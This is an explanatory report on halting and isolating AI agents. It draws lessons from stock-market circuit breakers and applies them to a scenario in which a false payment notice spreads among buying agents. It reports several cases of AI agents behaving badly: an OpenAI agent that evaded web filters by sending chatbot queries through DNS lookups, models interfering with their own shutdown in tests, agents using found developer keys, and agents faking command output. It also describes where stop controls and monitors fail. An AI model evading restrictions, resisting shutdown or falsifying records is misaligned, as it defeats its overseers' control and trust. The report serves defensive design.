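Most of the evidence on pausing automated actors comes from stock markets. US exchanges agreed on their first market-wide circuit breakers after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and several large investment firms, describes the rules in force at the time. Under those rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous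 day's close. A 13% fall has the same effect, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges changed the thresholds after each bad experience with them. The breaker first tripped in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5%. Trading reopened half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices fell to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later pointed out that the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%, but the crash of May 6, 2010 stopped at about 9%, so they lowered it to 7%.

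Since 2012, a mechanism called limit up-limit down has also paused trading in single stocks. Each stock has a price band that typically extends 5%, 10% or 20% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at or beyond the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*).

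### Whether pauses calm a market

The most famous pause stopped trading in a US stock index future for five seconds on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes that afternoon and then recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. One investor's program had been selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in them. According to the regulators' account, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FIA, a futures industry trade association, explains that the pause lets traders submit new orders to match the waiting automatic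 sell orders.

CME Group (2010), which runs that exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery and urged regulators to require something similar in other markets. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original selling program kept running until 2:51. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, in individual shares. Pausing the futures did not protect the roughly 14% of securities that fell further than the broader market that afternoon, some of them to one cent.

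In March 2020, the market-wide breaker tripped on four days. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quotes then became steadier. But prices kept falling after all four halts, reaching lows between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close. The group also compared the halt days with other days, but this comparison can't separate the effect of a halt from the effect of that day's news.

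*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups over the same period to cancel out influences common to both. It found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading reopened and that the gap between buying and selling quotes widened. Trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the hardest-hit stocks. The paper's overall judgement of circuit breakers was favourable.

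Guillaumie and colleagues at the European Union's securities regulator studied trading halts in individual instruments, using a sample of 10,000 instruments traded on EU venues between April and December 2016. The gap between buy and sell quotes widened there too, but volatility was significantly lower after a halt.

The results on volatility may differ because the price movements had different causes. Guillaumie and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that halts are most effective when traders without new information have pushed a price away from its real value. When the news is real, a halt only postpones the adjustment. The pandemic was real news, whereas a halt in one instrument may follow a mistyped order. The false notice is closer to a mistyped order, so a pause could help the marketplace, but only if someone uses it to establish that the notice is false.

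The 2020 halts also show how hard it is to stop everything at once, even with preparation. Exchange staff opened a conference call before each threshold was reached, and the industry tests its halt messages four times a year. But CME had to stop its futures by hand, about a minute late, after roughly 4,400 more contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. In the marketplace, a one-minute lag would let through 100 payments worth $20,000.

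### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and the rush can push prices down to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 is the usual example. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, studies the halts on January 4 and 7. According to MIT Sloan, those were two of the rule's first four days in operation. The authorities quickly abolished it. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. Guillaumie and colleagues offer this only as a potential explanation, because the market was already under stress and might have fallen that far anyway.

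Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, provide the main theoretical support. In their model, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as the price approaches the threshold for a halt, making the halt more likely. They report that market data support these predictions. In the model, breakers can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, so they don't conclude that breakers are always harmful.

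The Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% levels. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11, 2020 and then stopped falling, and fell 12.18% on March 16 without reaching 13%. This evidence is weak because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little or no time for a rush to sell before the halt. On March 16, the index crossed 7% one second after trading began. Only the March 18 halt, which followed a gradual midday decline, provides a reasonable test.

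Other analyses of the same month differ. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, while the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls breakers "ill-understood and understudied", which seems fair given how rarely market-wide ones trip.

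Buying agents could produce a magnet effect too, if they knew the rule and stood to lose from a halt. Suppose the marketplace normally counts 1,000 payments in ten minutes and stops all purchases when it counts 1,500. If half the agents saw the count rising and each brought forward one order, they would trip the breaker themselves. A breaker that holds only the payments to one suspicious account avoids this, because honest agents have no reason to hurry. If the marketplace needs a general breaker, it could change what triggers it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that tying a halt to volatility instead of a price level weakens the effect.

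### Activity on venues that stay open

Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange halted trading in an instrument, trading also fell drastically on the smaller venues that were still open. Investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a new price, so the halt did not simply send them elsewhere. The researchers call this a hidden circuit breaker. They could check for it because many of the instruments in their data trade on several venues at once, and usually only the main one halted.

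Deceived agents would probably not wait. The investors held back because they didn't know what the instrument was worth, but an agent that has accepted the notice already has an amount and an account number, and can send the money through another marketplace or by bank transfer. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within two days of losing the first. Pausing one platform would therefore probably stop less activity among agents than halting a main exchange does among investors, unless the firms also freeze the accounts their agents pay from.

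### What agents lack that markets have

The marketplace could easily adopt some of the exchanges' practices. Exchanges set the trigger and length of a halt in advance, run the trigger automatically, and rehearse the procedure. After 2020, the Working Group recommended that large trading firms also take part in at least one test a year.

It would be harder to find a substitute for the price. An index combines millions of decisions into one public number, updated every second, and people can tell from its recovery when the danger has passed. A population of agents has no such number. Payments might look normal while the notice was still spreading through messages, and diverted payments might drop only because the thief had changed accounts.

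Exchanges also have legal authority over trading on their systems, and US rules require all of them to halt together. The marketplace has authority only over its own platform, and no organisation is responsible for bringing together the operators of agents on all the other platforms.

A 20% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading until the next day, which gives people a night to work out what happened. Agents run around the clock, so a pause has no natural end. A 15-minute timer would be a poor substitute. A market halt gives buyers time to return, but the notice would still be in every inbox when the agents restarted. Tomašev and colleagues would require someone to classify the anomaly before the restart, which is safer but open-ended. If the diagnosis took three hours, the pause would delay $3.6 million of purchases.

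### Simulated halts among language-model agents

Until recently, there was almost no direct evidence on halting language-model agents. *Agentic Trading*, a survey from May 2026, found that the field lacked studies of the combined effect of many such agents on a market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, from September, partly fills that gap.

The experiment first measured how models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google trade. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time they were shown an unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation, and the OpenAI model sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. The experiment then placed hundreds of simulated agents with these habits in a market for one asset worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made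 a decision every four minutes.

The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that traded as the DeepSeek model did. In one test, an attacker posted the fake headline, and in the other, a large outside seller started a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

| Control | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 17.3% |
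| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The single-stock pause, which was designed for a different kind of trader, did not start in any of the 300 fake-headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that defines the price band fell along with the price. The automatic freeze worked much better because it measured price changes over a shorter period. Without using a language model, it stopped new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell by more than three times its normal variation within a minute.

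What a control does after it trips matters as much. The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. In the experiment, replacing this with a conventional stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares at the same point, turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. The same problem could arise in the marketplace if a control made every agent cancel its orders with a suspicious supplier and buy elsewhere, which might overwhelm the other suppliers.

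Slowing the agents reduced crashes only when there were few enough of them. With 200 DeepSeek-style or Google-style agents, the fake headline caused a crash in about 90% of runs when each agent sold everything in one order, and in none when it split the sale into four orders spread over its four-minute cycle. With 400 agents, every run crashed either way. Giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes reduced crashes to 13% of runs with 400 agents, but 97% of runs still crashed with 600. A throttle that works for one population size can therefore fail when more agents join, which suggests setting limits for the whole population as well as for each agent.

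The agents' ordinary trades also sometimes moved the price enough to trigger the freeze by mistake. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek-style agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Google-style agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three times the normal variation to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. That rate is tolerable for ten-minute pauses in share trading, but a marketplace that stopped $200,000 of purchases twice an hour would soon lose its customers.

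These results come from a market that favoured pausing. The asset had a known, fixed value, and simulated traders always bought when its price fell below that value, so waiting almost guaranteed a recovery. Results were similar in a variation where the value fell by 8%. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value instead of overshooting it by about 10%. But the simulation couldn't test for a magnet effect, because the models were given prices, holdings and headlines but weren't told when a halt was approaching.

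A marketplace could run its own simulations before choosing a response. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents try to limit a coming crash. An agent chooses between reducing traders' borrowed positions and providing emergency buying power, and it can first test both in a laboratory version of the market. The simulator then runs every option on a separate version of the market to measure how much worse the agent's choice was than the best one. In an exploratory study, all four AI systems tested made better choices on average with access to the laboratory. Neither option was a halt, but the marketplace could use the same design to compare a throttle, a delay and a full pause, provided its simulated agents spread false notices in roughly the way real ones do.

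## Stopping particular agents and confirming that they have stopped

Pausing the whole marketplace holds up every honest agent, so it would be better to stop only the 40 agents that are following the false notice at minute 30. Suppose their owners know which ones they are. Stopping even one involves several systems. The model runs on the developer's servers, while the operator runs a program that sends the model text, reads its output and carries out any action it contains, such as a payment. The program then reports the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Someone can break this cycle at several layers, but something keeps running in each case.

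### Where a stop can act

The mildest way to stop an agent is to instruct it to stop, which lets it clean up first, for instance by cancelling a half-placed order. But the agent reads the instruction only between steps, and if it has believed a false notice, it may think the instruction is fraudulent. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, as Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

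The operator can instead end the process, which is the running program that connects the model to its tools. Operating systems provide a termination request, which the program can delay while it cleans up, and a forced kill, which it can't delay. Neither necessarily stops other programs the agent has started, tasks it has scheduled or copies of it on other machines. Many companies also use software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and this software may restart a killed agent too.

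An operator can avoid these problems by shutting down the service that runs all the processes, but this also stops harmless work. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A container is a sealed-off environment for running a program.

Revoking an agent's credentials, such as the key to a payment account, doesn't stop its process or the model. The agent can still plan, and it can still write to other agents in any way that doesn't require the revoked credential. It may also have credentials that nobody gave it, which an operator can't revoke without knowing about them. OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

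A tool gateway is software that passes calls from agents to their tools. It is the most precise place to intervene because it can refuse some calls and allow others. For example, a firm could block payments to new payees while letting its agents continue to compare prices. However, a blocked agent keeps running and may look for a way to perform the same action without the gateway.

Blocking network traffic closes off many of those other ways, but the agent can still work on files on its own machine, and a firewall that checks only new connections leaves existing ones open. Filters also tend to cover some kinds of traffic better than others.

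Inference is the computation that produces a model's output. If the developer refuses to run it, the agent makes no new decisions, but the surrounding program can still finish carrying out the model's earlier output. If the model has written a script that makes fifty payments and the program has started running it, all fifty may go through.

Switching off the hardware stops everything running on those machines, including the script. Copies on other machines keep running, and investigators lose whatever was in memory. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into clusters of AI chips. He argues that most safety software is built on the assumption that someone can cut the power. Kill switches are a sensible precaution for a developer that might lose control of its own cluster. They suit the marketplace poorly,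 because the chips that serve 40 buying agents probably serve thousands of other customers too.

For those 40 agents, the gateway is the best place to start, since the payments cause the loss. The firms could then block messages to stop the notice spreading, and deal with credentials and processes afterwards. None of these steps recalls a payment that the bank has already accepted.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

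Many systems give agents access tokens, which are credentials that carry a digital signature and an expiry time. A service can check a token without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer can't recall the token. Revoking the agent's access only prevents it from getting a new token, and the current one still works until it expires.

Suppose a token is valid for 60 minutes and the order to stop comes at a random point in its life. The time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, so the agent keeps its access for an average of

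60 / 2 = 30 minutes.

In that time each of the 40 agents makes three payments, and together they send the thief $24,000, not counting payments by agents they convert in the meantime. After half an hour about 20 of the 40 can still pay. If the tokens expire independently, the last one runs out after an average of

60 × 40/41 ≈ 58.5 minutes,

so the firms have to wait nearly the full hour before they can treat the whole group as stopped. The delay is longer still if agents renew their tokens early. When every agent renews ten minutes before expiry, the time left is between 10 and 60 minutes, with an average of 35.

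Shortening the tokens' lifetime to five minutes cuts the average delay to two and a half minutes and the loss to $2,000. But the issuer then has to handle 12,000 renewals an hour, up from 1,000, for the 1,000 agents, and if it breaks down, every agent loses access within five minutes. A service could also check each token with the issuer every time an agent uses it. This makes revocation almost immediate and would add little load for the marketplace, which handles only 100 payments a minute.

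Agents often hold a longer-lived credential that they use to obtain new tokens. If an operator revokes an agent's current token but not this credential, the agent will resume work as soon as it obtains a new token.

Work already in progress adds to the delay. *Cancel a job*, a page in Galtea's software documentation, describes what happens when a customer cancels a batch of model runs. A queued job never starts, but if a job is already running, the program running it detects the cancellation signal only at its next checkpoint. The program then starts no new work, but everything it has already created remains.

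A status of "cancelled" may not mean that the work has ended. A user on Microsoft Learn (2025), Microsoft's help site, described cancelling a background job on the Azure OpenAI service and finding it "completed" a few minutes later, with the full response available. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. This is only one user's report, and Microsoft may have changed the service since, but operators should take "cancelled" to mean only that the request was received until they have checked the result.

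The time to a complete stop also depends on how many routes an agent has. When two controls block the same route, the faster one sets the stop latency. If a gateway starts blocking payments within five seconds, it doesn't matter that the agent's token lasts another hour. But if the bank also accepts that token directly, the agent can keep paying by that second route until the token expires.

### OpenAI's Control Room

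In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explain how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for a job ID. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
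2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. Whenever the job needs model output, its code sends a request with the ID to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may still run. If it may, the engine generates the output.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
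6. The next time the engine checks that ID, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

When a job uses several models, one stop order covers all of them, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the engines don't check with Control Room on every request. A cache stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of traffic. If a job made 100 requests a second, a permission stored for 30 seconds would replace 3,000 checks with one. But the engine keeps accepting a stopped job's requests until the stored permission expires.

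A stored permission is therefore much like a very short-lived access token. In 35 seconds, the 40 deceived agents would make two or three payments, worth about $470. OpenAI aims to reduce the delay to zero.

Raj explains that OpenAI put the control at the inference layer because its research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas requests for model output pass through a few uniform pieces of software. This seems the right choice, because if each experiment needed its own stop function, nobody could stop an experiment whose researcher had forgotten to include one.

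Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down, the engines deny all requests from the jobs it covers. The same happens if someone switches it off or tampers with it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report. An agent would therefore gain nothing by crashing it. The report adds that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that OpenAI is extending it to others. The drawback is that a fault in this one service can stop research across the company, including safety research.

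The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an order, so they don't include the time monitors and people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. Control Room can't undo anything the agent has done.

ETV Bharat notes that a stopped job's code keeps running and can continue to request output. That code could also finish running a script that the model wrote earlier, or get output from a model outside OpenAI that doesn't check with Control Room. Because a job's own code requests the job's ID, OpenAI also needs some way to prevent a stopped job from registering again.

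The evidence that the system works comes from OpenAI. CIOL points out that the company has not released independent test results or disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop agents, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### A run that took two and a half hours to stop

An earlier incident at OpenAI shows what can happen after an alarm is raised and before an agent is stopped. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training a research agent on a search task that required it to identify a person from clues about their life. OpenAI meant the agent to use only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes what the agent tried when its search tool returned nothing useful. It sent queries directly to other search engines, but they failed. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark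 called BrowseComp, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored web and searched them for the answer. Next it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a web filter blocked the request.

Finally, the agent found that its environment could still query the live internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS lookups to send questions to a chatbot. After the first attempts failed, it raised its script's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris". It sent 18 more questions the same way. Fourteen contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to search or reach the web through DNS, but the agent never identified the person.

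Each refusal in this sequence closed one route but left the agent free to look for another. An operator that blocks an agent's payments at a gateway should expect that the agent may look for another route, and should watch what it tries next.

CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times.

| Event | Time | Since the first outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives its first answer from outside | 9:50:23 a.m. | 0 |
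| Monitoring raises a top-priority alert | 10:02:11 a.m. | 12 minutes |
| A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | About 10:05 a.m. | Under 15 minutes |
| Staff stop the run by hand | 12:34:30 p.m. | 2 hours 44 minutes |

Detection took 12 minutes and a person responded less than three minutes later. Nearly all of the delay came after that. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and NDTV quotes the company as saying that when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". When a run continues after a top-priority alert, it can be unclear whether the automatic stop failed or someone looked at the alert and decided to let the run continue. A simple remedy is for the system to display whether anyone has ordered a stop, and to raise a separate alarm if the run is still active a minute later.

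OpenAI already had a 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a month earlier. If the rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it by about 10:32, two hours before they did.

Control Room would have ended the model's output by 10:02:46 if the monitoring system had sent it a stop order at the moment of the alert. If the order had still depended on the same confused people, Control Room would have made almost no difference, because its 35-second delay would have started shortly before 12:34. So the direct link from the monitors to the stop is more valuable than the short delay. 凤凰网 reports that this link exists and that the monitors can raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk.

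Even a perfect link between alert and shutdown won't stop an agent if the monitor rates the event too low. A later review found other cases of outside DNS access that had not received the expected alert severity, according to CircleID. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks on this route and restricted DNS lookups to approved addresses. It also paused tool use by its most capable models and resumed work on October 1 after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

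OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and a few questions to a chatbot about a search task probably did little harm. But if the firms in the marketplace ordered a stop at minute 30, the same two-and-a-half-hour delay would increase the loss from $7,000 to about $2.3 million.

### What commercial switches stop

Companies also supply operators with stopping controls. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches. The term covers controls of very different scope, so a buyer needs to know whether a switch stops one request, one session, one agent or a whole account.

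A request-level switch cancels a single piece of work, such as the Azure background job that later turned out to have finished. This is useful for a mistaken order, but it doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, a continuous stretch of work that may last hours and include thousands of requests. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit, because a series of steps can be worrying even when no single step is. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

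That design suits a programmer who can look at the code and see what went wrong. It would protect a buying firm less well, because the firm's staff would see a payment to a familiar supplier, with a notice explaining the new bank details, and might well approve it. A pause also doesn't stop the same agent's other sessions.

Stopping one agent everywhere requires an identity that stays with it across sessions and tools. Control Room's job ID does this for research jobs inside one company, but many operators have nothing equivalent. If a firm's 25 agents share one login to the marketplace, neither the firm nor the marketplace can use that login to stop only one of them.

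An account-level switch avoids this problem by stopping everything the customer runs. If one of the 25 agents is following the notice, the switch also delays $4,800 of legitimate purchases every ten minutes. That may be acceptable for an hour, but a firm will hesitate to use the switch on a weak suspicion, and the number of deceived agents doubles every ten minutes that it waits.

The broadest switch takes a model offline for all its users. Raj reports that OpenAI handles its public services separately from Control Room and already has systems for taking deployed models offline. If all forty firms used the same model, taking it offline would stop all 1,000 agents and cut off everyone outside the marketplace who relied on it.

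Vendors' claims about how quickly they can stop an agent are hard to compare, because one may measure from detection and another from the order to stop. They may also define "stopped" differently. A vendor can truthfully claim that its switch acts in one second if it means that the agent receives no new model output after that, even if a payment script the agent started runs for another five minutes. Buyers should ask how long it takes until the agent's last effect on outside systems, and then measure that time themselves.

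Buyers also need to find out who can use each switch. The commentator Goryachev advises companies to establish which shutdown decisions are theirs and which are the vendor's before signing a contract. In the marketplace, a firm can end its own agents' processes, but it can't refuse them inference, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

### Running a stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an operator stops a team of agents and then checks that every one has stopped. Goryachev writes that an untested shutdown plan "is a belief". He recommends recording who may stop an agent outside business hours and when someone last tested the whole procedure.

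A firm in the marketplace could run the drill on its 25 agents, with all payments going to a dummy account. The agents should be busy with different tasks when they are told to stop, since an idle agent is easy to stop. One might be waiting for a supplier's reply, another might have an order scheduled for the evening, a third might have passed part of its task to another agent, and a fourth might have a payment script running. The testers should also program one agent to ignore instructions to stop, to confirm that the other controls work without its cooperation.

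The staff on call shouldn't know the date of a drill in advance, and some drills should take place at night. In at least one, the testers should secretly disable the automatic stop and measure how long people take to notice and act. OpenAI's run continued for two and a half hours because the automatic stop didn't work and people were slow to respond, and a drill in which every control worked would not have exposed that problem.

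The testers have to decide in advance what counts as stopped. Silence isn't enough, because each buying agent pays only once every ten minutes, and a running agent can therefore look stopped for nine. It gets harder if the payments come at irregular times. If an agent makes one payment every ten minutes on average but at random moments, the chance that it stays silent for t minutes while still running is

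e^(−t/10),

which is 5% after 30 minutes and 1% after 46. Waiting is a slow way to find out, and during a real outbreak the firm couldn't afford it.

A better definition is that an agent has stopped when it can no longer cause new effects outside its own software, and nothing it started earlier will cause them later. Testers can check most of this within minutes by trying to make each layer fail.

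| Layer | What testers try after the order | Record that supports a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Process | List every program running under the agent's identity, including those it launched | End time of each program, from the machine that ran it |
| Credentials | Use each of the agent's credentials from another computer | Refusals by the services that normally accept them |
| Tool gateway | Submit a small payment to the dummy account | The refusal, and the time of the last payment accepted |
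| Network | Open a connection and look up an outside address | The blocked attempts, and the time of the last outgoing traffic |
| Inference | Request model output under the agent's ID | The denial, and the time of the last output |
| Pending work | Look for scheduled tasks, queued orders and tasks given to other agents | A list showing who cancelled or completed each one |

An agent's statement that it has stopped proves very little, and so does a log that the agent can edit. The best records come from parties outside the firm, such as the marketplace's list of payments. For each agent, the firm should record when someone ordered it to stop and when its last outside effect occurred. The time between the two is the measured stop latency, and the slowest agent's latency matters more than the average.

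The clocks on these systems have to be synchronized. If the marketplace's clock runs a minute behind the firm's, payments made in the first minute after the order will appear to have been made before it. With 40 agents, about four payments would be missed this way.

If any service accepts tokens that nobody can revoke, the testers should keep watching until every token issued before the stop order has expired. With 60-minute tokens, the drill lasts at least an hour.

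Pending work needs particular attention because it can grow while everything appears quiet. In one case described on OpenAI's status page, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. A stopped buying agent could build up a similar backlog of orders, so the firm should check what is in the queue before it counts the drill as a success.

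One successful drill is weak evidence that the next stop will work. Even if the firm passes a drill every month for a year, the results don't rule out a failure rate of one in five, because a procedure that failed 22% of the time would still pass twelve in a row about 5% of the time. The 25 agents in each drill don't count as 25 separate tests, because they run the same software and would probably fail together. The firm could also stop one dummy agent automatically every day. A year without a failure would make a software failure rate above about 0.8% unlikely, but the daily test wouldn't involve the people who have to give the order.

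## Isolating compromised agents

A stop order works only on agents that somebody has identified. At minute 60 of the outbreak, 320 of the 1,000 buying agents are following the false notice, and nobody has a list of them. Quarantine therefore starts with finding them. It also has to preserve each agent's memory, which may show where the notice came from.

### The procedure

1. Choose the agents to isolate.
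2. Save their memory, pending work and logs.
3. Cut their messages and their access to tools.
4. Revoke their credentials.
5. Reroute the work that depended on them.
6. Remove the cause before any of them returns.

The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes how to automate the middle of this sequence. When an alarm exceeds a set severity, software copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks every request from the agent's account by attaching a deny rule, which keeps the account intact for investigators. Finally, it notifies the workflows that rely on the agent so they switch to a safe fallback. The guide warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent could then restart with the same permissions.

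The 320 deceived agents send the thief $6,400 a minute, so if the firms take two minutes to copy the memory before holding payments, they lose $12,800. They can avoid most of this loss by holding an agent's payments at the tool gateway as soon as they suspect the agent, and then copying its memory.

The saved logs should include records that the agent couldn't edit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, found that agents had faked the output of some commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes were all small in scale, but they could still mislead an investigator who relied on an agent's own transcript.

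Research systems differ in which messages they cut. *G-Safeguard* (2025) removes only a suspect's outgoing links, while *BlindGuard* (2025) cuts links in both directions. Cutting outgoing messages stops an agent from misleading other agents, but a compromised buying agent could still pay a thief, so its operator has to block its tools too.

Rerouting can spread the problem if the replacement inherits the suspect agent's notes. An instruction to "pay the supplier at its new account" is as harmful as the original notice. The replacement should start from the firm's original purchase request and take the bank details from a verified record.

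### Finding suspects by behaviour

At minute 60, the firms can identify only 160 of the 320 deceived agents from payment records. The other 160 accepted the notice in the last ten minutes and haven't made a payment since. If the firms isolated only the agents that had paid, there would be 320 deceived agents again ten minutes later.

Other behavioural tests check for changes that come before the harmful action. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes managing agents at financial institutions by comparing their written reasoning with their reasoning during approved test runs. Software converts each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the recent average and the approved one. If the distance is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews the agent while it keeps working. If the distance is greater, or the review takes too long, the agent is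 quarantined.

Their simulation shows how easily a badly set threshold can isolate healthy agents. For the riskiest class, they compare 500 approved runs with the latest 100, and the random variation in that comparison is proportional to

1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012.

A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 approved runs into two halves and comparing those, which gives

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008.

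The live comparison is noisier than the one that set the threshold, so about 90% of healthy agents in this class exceeded a threshold meant to flag 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by matching the sample sizes. They used synthetic data, so real agents might vary in ways that the fix doesn't cover.

### Tracing contacts

Contact tracing starts from agents known to be compromised and follows their messages and delegated tasks. Delegated tasks matter because an agent that received a notice with the wrong account number can hand over an order containing that number without passing on the notice.

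Isolating every agent that has received a message from a compromised agent works only early in an outbreak. Suppose each agent writes to five others at random every ten minutes. The 20 agents deceived at minute 20 would reach about 93 healthy agents in the next ten minutes. The 320 deceived at minute 60 would reach about 540 of the remaining 680. Most healthy agents would then have received some message from a deceived agent, so the firms would need to know which ones received the notice itself.

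An agent's contacts still help interpret a weak test. Suppose a behavioural test catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. At minute 10, when only 1% of agents are compromised, a flagged agent has about a 15% chance of being compromised. If we also know the agent received the notice, and half of the agents that receive it accept it, the chance rises to about 95%.

Tracing can also run backwards. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent infected by messages must have at least one compromised contact, and that following such contacts leads back to a source. Their detector uses this to check its own results. If it flags an agent with no compromised contacts, it either clears the agent or rechecks the agents around it. This reasoning fails if agents can also pick up false information from a shared file, because an infected agent may then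 have no compromised contacts.

### One failure among seventeen agents

A firm can also identify suspect agents by their position in a dependency graph, which shows whose output each agent uses. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulate this with an inventory of 17 agents at a financial institution. They make AG-01 fail its behavioural test, then block every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This blocks six agents and leaves ten running.

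| Agent | Job | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-01 | Directs trades | None | Failed |
| AG-05 | Monitors position limits | AG-01 | Blocked |
| AG-07 | Calculates exposure to trading partners | AG-01 | Blocked |
| AG-10 | Warns of limit breaches | AG-04, AG-05 | Blocked |
| AG-11 | Retrieves internal data | AG-05 | Blocked |
| AG-13 | Looks up reference data | AG-07 | Blocked |
| AG-15 | Formats reports | AG-09, AG-10 | Blocked |

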